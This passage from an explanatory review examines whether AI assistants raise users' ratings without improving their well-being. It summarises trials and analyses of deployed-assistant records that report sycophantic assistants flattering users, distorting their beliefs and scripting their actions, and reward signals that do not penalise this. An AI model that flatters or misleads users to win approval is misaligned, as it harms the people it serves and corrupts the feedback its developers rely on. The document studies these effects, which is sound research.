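Satisfaction is also vaguer than a political position. "The minimum wage should rise to $15" means the same thing before and after a conversation, but "I'm satisfied with how my career is going" depends on what the speaker compares it with. If an assistant tells a user that many people feel stuck at her career stage, she may give a higher rating without changing any belief about her own job. Such a conversation may contain few facts to check, so the link between checkable claims and persuasion may not apply.

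The political experiments may also understate how much personal information helps a model persuade. A model can argue for statehood without knowing anything about the listener, but it has to know about a rejected job application to present it more favorably. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when given a profile of the user. That is a different outcome from persuasion, but it is consistent with this concern.

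Assistants also have an advantage in time and attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. But someone who asks an assistant about her own career has chosen the topic and may happily talk for an hour. She may also want to believe that her plan is good, in which case she would resist the assistant less than she would a model arguing against her politics.

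The user then rates the conversation when its influence is strongest. If influence on satisfaction faded as fast as GPT-4o's influence on political opinions, a 10-point boost would shrink to about 4 points within a month. A political campaign loses most of such a gain if the election is a month away, but an assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation is rewarded for all 10 points.

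## Trials that follow users after the conversation

Researchers can randomly assign people to assistants and ask about their lives days or weeks later, rather than rely on ratings given at the end of a conversation. In trials of general-purpose assistants, people have mostly liked the conversations and often acted on them, but there has been little sign that they ended up happier. Chatbots built to support mental health have had better results, though usually compared with people who received nothing.

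### Following advice without feeling better

The user with the stalled career resembles the participants in a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants filled in questionnaires, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and then had one of nine randomly assigned versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific actions, and included the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, they talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

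Of the participants who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed a hobby. The hobby figure is high partly because GPT-4o, which gives advice about almost anything, made suggestions in those conversations too. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

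The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), indistinguishable from zero. If the score has the usual scaling, one unit is about a standard deviation, so even the top of that interval would be a very small benefit. The early dip could have occurred even if the advice was good, because discussing a problem for 20 minutes is less pleasant than discussing a hobby.

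The averages do not seem to hide a group harmed by the advice. In every version, roughly 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests of depression and anxiety, and the rates were about the same whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. However, a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one.

People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at follow-up. But the advice may not have caused this difference. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow it, and people who are ready to change their lives may both follow more advice and feel better anyway. Suppose the advice has no effect, and half of 100 participants are determined to change and will improve by 0.28 regardless, while the other half won't improve at all. If 90% of the determined half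 and 60% of the others follow the advice, the 75 followers improve by 0.17 on average and the 25 non-followers by 0.06, a difference of 0.11.

The hobby group gives some reason to suspect this kind of explanation. In that group, people who followed the advice improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, and it would be odd if hobby tips did more for well-being than advice about health or marriage. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and someone who wants to please the researchers may say both that she followed it and that she feels better.

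But the random comparison can't rule out a benefit from following advice. If following any advice raised well-being by 0.11, a group with 16 percentage points more followers would average only about 0.02 higher, well inside the interval. The trial shows that discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more for well-being than discussing a hobby with it. Because every group had a conversation, the trial can't show whether both kinds helped a little or neither did.

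It also doesn't show that people overrated the advice. At follow-up, the researchers asked whether the advice people had followed had made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers, in line with their well-being scores. Personalization also moved ratings of the advice and well-being in the same direction. When the model had access to a participant's details, advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, people who followed the advice rated it somewhat higher, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than without the details. This pattern is consistent with improvement, though personalization only brought people with problems level with the hobby group.

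### Sycophancy over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how much an assistant agreed with its users. Their longest study assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Because language models tend to agree with users by default, the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove praise and validation from the neutral version. They chose dilemmas in which agreement could cause harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep.

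Participants found conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with the neutral one and felt better after them. Yet the sycophantic version did not affect their emotional well-being over the study any differently from the neutral or challenging version. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, which they rated 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

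People in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, so their social lives may not have changed much. Ibrahim and colleagues think their standard of comparison changed. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. The difference was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. This analysis is correlational, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people weakened one rival explanation. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral conversation did.

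Whether this effect is a real loss depends on the theory of well-being. If a woman's friends are as kind as before but she now enjoys them less, a hedonist would say her life has got worse. On the working definition of real satisfaction, her friendships may be as good as ever, and the assistant has made her underrate them. The gap would then be negative for her friendships but positive for the assistant. Both readings are tentative, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference was less than a fifth of a point.

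Reported satisfaction can also rise simply because people keep using an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes on each of five days. The chatbot had no information about some participants, a record of earlier conversations with others, and questionnaire answers from the rest. In all three groups, ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth. Perceived closeness rose just as fast. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

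Personalization had no clear effect on those trends, though both personalized groups were less willing to take the advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot has information about them before they have got to know it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study with 20 daily sessions, access to past conversations likewise made no difference to users' social and emotional health.

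Ratings may have risen because people learned to ask better questions and got more out of the chatbot, or because they grew fond of it and judged the same help more generously. The results can't separate these explanations, because they include no measure of well-being and the last survey came right after the fifth conversation. They also leave out the roughly 10% of people who started the sessions but dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot least.

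### Loneliness and heavy use

In the longest of the trials of general-purpose assistants, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, so many did little more than the study required.

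Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time participants spent socializing with people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues point out. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so someone who lost a friend in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

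The effects of the random assignment are less clear. The March 2025 text of the paper reports that voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. This comparison is hard to interpret because being assigned either voice led people to talk longer (5.56 and 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text), and controlling for something the treatment changed can create or hide differences. A second version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial therefore gives reason to worry about heavy use but doesn't show that use causes harm.

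A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia had a better comparison. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" designed to be highly supportive, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Yet the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if you ask them right after they talk to an AI. Even a sincere thumbs-up at that moment could be a poor guide to how lonely the student will be at the end of the two weeks.

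### Chatbots that seem to have helped

Flourish is a mobile app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to about half of 486 students at three US colleges, chosen at random, for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. By the sixth week, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others ($d = 0.33$). They also gained more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster.

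Some of these effects came from preventing a decline. The control group became less mindful over the semester, while the students with the app stayed the same. A before-and-after rating of the app would have missed this benefit, and a user might well say that the app had done nothing for her, which would be a negative gap.

The app did not measurably change negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Students used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and few had reason to expect a large change in clinical symptoms. Cachia and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing the app with a waiting list can't show how much of the effect came from the app's content and how much from taking part in something. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

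The effects are larger for people with clinical symptoms. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapist–patient dialogues written by experts. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half received Therabot at once, and the rest waited eight weeks. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores after four weeks had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 without it, on a scale from 0 to 27. The advantage remained at eight weeks. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

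Patients in this trial reported both high satisfaction and real progress. They rated their satisfaction at 5.30 out of 7 and described a bond with Therabot about as strong as outpatients usually form with a therapist. Staff supervised the chatbot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as messages about suicide, and correcting inappropriate replies 13 times. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, because people on a waiting list may improve less than people who get any kind of attention.

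A chatbot may not need special design to have some of this effect. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot among 147 adults over three weeks. ChatGPT users had instructions to treat it as a therapist and talk about whatever was bothering them. Relative to no chatbot, depression fell about as much with ChatGPT ($d = -0.44$) as with the app ($d = -0.47$). But neither had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, and well-being rose by a non-significant 0.12 with the app and 0.20 with ChatGPT. The trial was a small pilot, and only 39% of the app group and 62% of the ChatGPT group finished all their sessions.

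This result looks more favourable to GPT-4o than the one from Luettgau and colleagues, but the two are compatible because one trial compared several conversations with none and the other compared one conversation with another. A review of chatbots for university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, shows the same pattern. Chatbots lowered depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to little or no treatment. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage for depression, although they were too small to rule out a large one. A second review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a similar effect on depression ($d = -0.40$, from ten studies) but almost none on anxiety. Much of the benefit may well come from having a regular,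 attentive conversation of any kind.

A single conversation with an assistant can sometimes improve a person's well-being as well as change their judgment. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them reconsider their beliefs about a recent breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in the control group ($d = -0.26$). However, the advantage had shrunk since the first week, and only 173 people responded at one month.

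### The cost of moving a judgment and the cost of moving well-being

The trials don't measure the costs in the two-cost model, but they do show how far people moved for the time they spent talking.

| Trial | Time with assistant | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, short study | One conversation | Neutral assistant | Emotional support +0.54, esteem support +0.73, straight afterwards |
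| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | Hobby conversation | Well-being −0.02 after 2–3 weeks |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | One session | Control group | Distress −0.26 after a month |
| Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT group | About 1.5 hours | No chatbot | Well-being +0.20 after 3 weeks (not significant) |
| Cachia and colleagues | 0.5 to 2 hours | Waiting list | Positive feelings +0.33 after 6 weeks |
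| Heinz and colleagues | About 6 hours | Waiting list | Depression −3.5 points out of 27 after 4 weeks |

All the effects except the last are in standard deviations, or roughly so. The first row comes from a separate experiment in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and then rated its support. They rated the sycophantic assistant as much more caring and validating, but rated its practical information about the same as the neutral one's ($d = 0.07$, not significant).

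If those conversations lasted 20 minutes, sycophancy changed ratings of support by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations per hour. The effect on lasting well-being was 0.12 per hour at the top of the interval from Luettgau and colleagues, 0.13 for the ChatGPT group in the pilot, and 0.17 to 0.66 for Flourish, depending on how long students used the app. If the breakup session also took 20 minutes, its effect on distress was about 0.8 per hour. On these assumptions, an hour changed people's judgment of the assistant between 2 and 18 times as much as it changed how they felt weeks later.

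Evidence from outside AI also suggests that well-being is hard to raise. McGuire and Kaiser's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Cash Transfers* combined 45 studies of programmes that gave people money in low- and middle-income countries, covering 116,999 people. After an average of two years, recipients' subjective well-being was 0.13 standard deviations higher and their mental health 0.07 higher. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 2, the first figure is about a quarter of a point. Larger payments had larger effects, but if giving money to people who have very little raises well-being by a quarter of a point, a 20-minute talk about someone's career would probably not raise it much.

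The same benchmark is also a reason for caution about the positive results. The reported effect of two hours or less with Flourish on students was two and a half times that of cash on poor households, probably because the figures measure different things. The Flourish figure is a difference in positive feelings while students still had the app. The cash figure is an average over two years, long enough for any early delight to have worn off.

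The range of 2 to 18 deserves similar caution, because the standard deviations being compared aren't equivalent. Someone's opinion of a chatbot she has just met is easier to shift by one standard deviation than her feelings about her life, which depend on her health, family and income. Participants rated support within minutes but well-being after weeks, when some of the influence would have faded, as it did in the political experiments. The comparison groups also vary, from a different style of assistant to no assistant. Dividing by hours assumes that every hour has the same effect, but the first conversation about a breakup may have a far greater effect than the tenth.

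The two sides of the comparison overlap in the case of the breakup chatbot. It changed nothing about people's situation except what they believed about a relationship that had ended, but this influence relieved distress they wanted to be rid of. A developer who tried to suppress all influence on users' judgments of their lives would also remove this benefit.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers the clearest comparison, because the same people supplied both kinds of measure. Sycophancy made the conversations seem more helpful but did not measurably improve emotional well-being. In the two-cost model, this way of getting better reports added influence but no detectable improvement. It was also very easy, since the researchers only had to change the assistant's instructions.

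### What self-reports and fixed models leave open

These trials measure "real" well-being only through users' own reports, and a conversation's influence on those reports might last until the follow-up. Suppose that a conversation improves a user's well-being by $q$, that its influence raises her rating by a further $m$, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the influence remains weeks later. Her answer right after the conversation reflects $q + m$, and her answer at follow-up reflects $q + \rho m$. If $q = 2$, $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.4$, which is about the fraction of a political opinion shift that lasted a month, the two answers are 12 and 6. A researcher who treated the follow-up answer as the truth would estimate the gap as 6 instead of 10, and the benefit as 6 instead of 2.

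This makes a null result at follow-up more informative than a positive one. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference after two to three weeks, so there was little sign of extra improvement or extra lasting influence, unless the two cancelled out. A higher score in the Flourish trial could come from either. Students who knew they had received a well-being app may also have felt they ought to be doing well. Measuring something other than feelings would help, but Cachia and colleagues leave students' grades and whether they stay in college to later research.

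The trials also provide little evidence about whether ratings become relatively easier to move than well-being as assistants become more capable, which is what the claim requires. They suggest only that the assistants people tried could influence ratings more easily than they could improve well-being. Suppose one model's conversations move ratings by 0.5 standard deviations and lasting well-being by 0.05, a ratio of 10. If a more capable model moves ratings by 0.6 and well-being by 0.12, ratings are still easier to move, but the ratio has halved and the claim is wrong.

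None of these trials varied a model's capability while holding its training on users' satisfaction fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues instead kept one model and varied how much it agreed with people. Participants in that trial, in those by Luettgau and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, and in the ChatGPT group of the Czech-led pilot mostly talked to some version of GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. Repeating the trials with a current assistant would show whether it helps people more, but any change in the gap could come from differences in either ability or training.

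## Ratings and regret in the records of deployed assistants

Companies hold records of conversations that users chose to have, rather than had at a researcher's request as in a trial, and some of these carry a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), mostly from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, studied such records for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They found that users gave above-average approval to conversations that could mislead them. Approval fell when users regretted what they had done as a result, but not when they had come to believe something false.

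### Potential and actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Because transcripts seldom reveal a user's values, the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, whether or not it did. An assistant could distort a user's beliefs by telling her that her partner is "clearly a narcissist", her value judgments by ruling on whether she is a good person, and her actions by writing a breakup message that she sends word for word.

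The main sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those very unlikely to matter, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for "actualized" distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that the harm had occurred.

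According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

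Signs of actual distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions, with none for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,300 would amount to roughly 76,000 conversations daily.

### Approval with and without regret

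Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table shows how approval compared with that average.

| Distortion of | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs of actual distortion | Did the "actual" label require regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
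| Beliefs | Above average | Above average | No |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average | Yes |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average | Yes |

The exception for beliefs matters because regret usually depends on a visible consequence. A message to an ex-partner gets a reply, or gets the sender blocked. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A user whom the assistant has convinced that her colleagues are spying on her sees no comparable consequence. Some users who adopted false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or became isolated, yet most went on believing. Someone who believes she is being persecuted can even explain such losses as part of the plot, for example when a friend pulls away.

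Liang and colleagues closed the gap between shoppers' reported and real satisfaction by asking for ratings after the shoppers learned whether a product met their needs. Delaying ratings in the same way would probably catch a message that a user came to regret. It would miss a false belief that the user still holds, because the assistant's influence would raise the later rating too. Many of these beliefs are also hard to check. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which a user may never find out.

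### How much of the pattern comes from the method

The definitions produce part of the contrast. Opus could label a value judgment or an action as actually distorted only if the user expressed regret or disowned it. This excluded users who sent a scripted message and were delighted with the result, so low approval within the group was almost guaranteed. For beliefs, a remark such as "thanks for opening my eyes" could be enough, and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-up. We therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how often following Claude's scripts ends in regret. But it suggests that users lower their ratings when they notice a bad outcome in time, and that people can be misled and remain pleased.

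The result for value judgments is the weakest. Opus found no actual distortion of value judgments in the main sample, and the researchers could not find a clear example when they tested the label, so the low approval presumably comes from very few conversations.

The higher approval for *potential* distortion has a milder version of the same problem, though it doesn't depend on regret. The instructions to Opus treated user pushback as a sign of lower severity. Someone who argues with Claude is therefore less likely to enter the high-potential group, and is probably more likely to give a thumbs-down.

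Users also choose whether to rate. Suppose that a share $s$ of users are satisfied, that satisfied users click with probability $a$, and that dissatisfied users click with probability $b$. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up is then

$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

If 80% of users are satisfied and everyone is equally likely to click, approval is 80%. If validation makes satisfied users twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, approval rises to 89% even though the share of satisfied users hasn't changed. Selection could work the other way, because a rating shares the whole conversation with Anthropic, and a user who has confided something painful may prefer not to send it. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic area, so differences between groups such as programmers and people seeking relationship advice can't explain it. But users who want validation may differ from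 other users within the same topic.

Timing could slightly raise the approval rate of conversations with potential for distortion, because both approval and the share of such conversations were higher in the later months. If these conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would raise their approval from 79.8% to about 80.7%.

Classifier error is less likely to have created the pattern. In a test on 50 conversations, Opus gave the same severity as a human labeller in 74% of 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. Random errors would put ordinary conversations into the high-potential group and shrink any difference in approval by pulling the group towards the average. Only errors related to approval could produce a difference, for example if Opus mistook a user's gratitude for uncritical acceptance.

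Errors are a bigger problem for estimates of rare events. Opus flagged severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If it wrongly flagged just 0.05% of all conversations, about two thirds of the cases it flagged would be errors. A test on 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out.

### Whether a preference model rewards the same conversations

High approval can shape an assistant only if it affects training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and they used best-of-$n$ sampling to see which answers the preference model favoured.

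Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which a reward model learns users' preference for such answers and training amplifies it. But the preference model didn't penalize them either, so training on it might leave their rate about the same. The evidence is limited because the conversations were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, sometimes giving different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

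One of the examples also raises doubts about what the label measures. A user with a report due at 5 p.m. hadn't eaten by 1 p.m., was too tired to think, and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. The grader labeled the first answer disempowering, but the user may well have been better off with it.

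Sharma and colleagues accept that users' approval could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Anthropic also stresses that users in these conversations usually asked for verdicts and scripts, and that Claude provided them. Some of the extra approval may therefore come from better help, especially when the decision is small and the advice is sound. But a user who asks whether to leave her husband has much more to lose from an overconfident answer.

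### A rise with several possible causes

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Approval also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Both trends are consistent with Claude having become better at winning approval through influence, but also with Claude having become more useful and people having started to bring it more personal problems.

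Sharma and colleagues could not separate several explanations:

- Users may have become more comfortable disclosing personal trouble or asking for advice.
- The people who use Claude, or the people who choose to rate it, may have changed.
- Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that complaints about them took up less of the feedback.
- New models may have behaved differently.

Fewer complaints can raise the share of rated conversations that have potential for distortion, even if Claude's treatment of people doesn't change. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 300 are complaints about basic failures. If 200 of those complaints disappear from the sample, the 30 conversations go from 3% of it to 3.75%, a 25% relative increase.

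A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have been more sudden. Signs of actual belief distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025 and then partly declined. Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and flattery, although a less sycophantic model could still be more persuasive.

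Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users were drawn to such conversations. In months when mental health and psychology made up more of the feedback, conversations on that topic had more potential for distortion ($r = 0.92$). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. Both figures come from only about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

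### Companion chatbots and low well-being

The Claude records contain no measure of users' well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Rise of AI Companions*, using a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. Of these users, 237 also donated chat logs containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Almost 93% of those who donated logs had at least one conversation involving companionship.

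People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users ($\beta = -0.48$). This association also appeared in the analysis based on chat logs, so it does not depend only on how people described themselves. More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being ($\beta = 0.27$), but not in the chat-log analysis.

In Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the survey, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't establish that AI use causes the loneliness, because it measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, the companions may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a bereavement, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

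Such a correlation can appear even when the chatbot helps its users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely and rate their well-being at 3 out of 7, while the other 800 rate theirs at 5. If 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others seek companionship from a chatbot, and it has no effect on anyone, the companionship users will average 4.1 and everyone else 4.7. If the chatbot raised the companionship users' well-being by 0.2 points, their average would still be lower. There is some reason to suspect this kind of selection in the survey, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship.

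OpenAI's analysis of its own platform has the same limitation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users, alongside the 28-day randomized trial with MIT. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, as they did in the trial. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average rating would reveal little about them, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

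Following the same people over time can help show which way an effect runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured intensive use, companionship and personal disclosure at the start, and none of the three directly predicted well-being a year later after adjustment for initial well-being and later use. There were small indirect links (−0.02 to −0.03): people who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those more engaged then had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

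These indirect links have the same problem as before, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot as a result. Dropout adds further uncertainty because users who started with higher well-being or used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to complete the second survey. A statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

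Among people who returned for the follow-up, those who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be still using them (odds ratio 1.95). The follow-up found no corresponding gain in well-being, so their continued use may not be a sign of satisfaction, though a company could easily interpret it as one.

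## Whether users and markets detect satisfaction without benefit

If a company mistakes continued use for satisfaction, its users may eventually notice, because they live with the results of the advice they take. The user with the stalled career will eventually know whether she got the promotion. She can then complain, warn her friends or switch to another company's assistant. Even if only some professionals, reviewers and disappointed customers can tell a helpful assistant from a flattering one, their opinions can reach everybody else. A company that sells subscriptions also needs people to be content after a year, which a five-star rating at the end of a chat doesn't guarantee. People have also learned from long experience to discount what salesmen and flatterers tell them. On this view, an assistant that raises reported satisfaction without helping its users gets good ratings for a while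 and then loses those users to a rival that does help them.

The argument assumes that people can recognize help when they get it, and that they prefer it to flattery.

### Sycophantic advice that still helped

The best evidence for this view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. They then made their final choice.

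Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet it brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this by 0.22. If people had taken its arguments at face value, the two groups would have ended up further apart, which 82% of 249 researchers in a separate survey expected. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer.

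With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured the participant's leaning, and the convergence almost disappeared (0.03, not significantly different from zero). Participants didn't know which version they had. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference was only marginally significant.

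These results contradict the idea that users always want more flattery, but the extra sycophancy lowered the chatbot's usefulness rating by only 2% while removing about 85% of its effect on choices. Convergence isn't necessarily a benefit, because there is no correct amount to give a stranger. But the more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, a loss that a developer watching only the ratings would barely have noticed.

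Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users discount the slant they expect. Suppose a user knows that an assistant usually finds six arguments for her view and four against, whichever view she states. She then learns nothing about whether she is right from hearing six in favour. If she hears only four, she should reconsider, because even an assistant that favours her view couldn't find more. If she hears eight, she becomes more confident, which is a mistake if the assistant is more sycophantic than she realizes. Participants who used the more sycophantic chatbot were in this last position.

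Other results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they knew better what to discount. Convergence was greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, but it didn't depend on how long people chatted. These are correlations, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

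Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the market was pushing towards flattery by sending their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points per year).

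The lack of a trend counts against the claim that capability widens the gap, because models became much more capable over the same period. But it isn't evidence that markets correct sycophancy, because sycophancy should then have fallen. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already offer about as much validation as users like, which could still be more than is good for them. Their measure counts arguments regardless of how convincing they are, so a model could become more persuasive without scoring higher.

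The experiment was also very different from everyday use. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes, most decisions involved a few dollars or none, and participants rated the chatbot immediately after choosing. A user who talks to an assistant about her marriage every evening may find it harder to correct for the assistant's slant. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity, such as politics and personal conflicts.

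### People who preferred to hear that they were right

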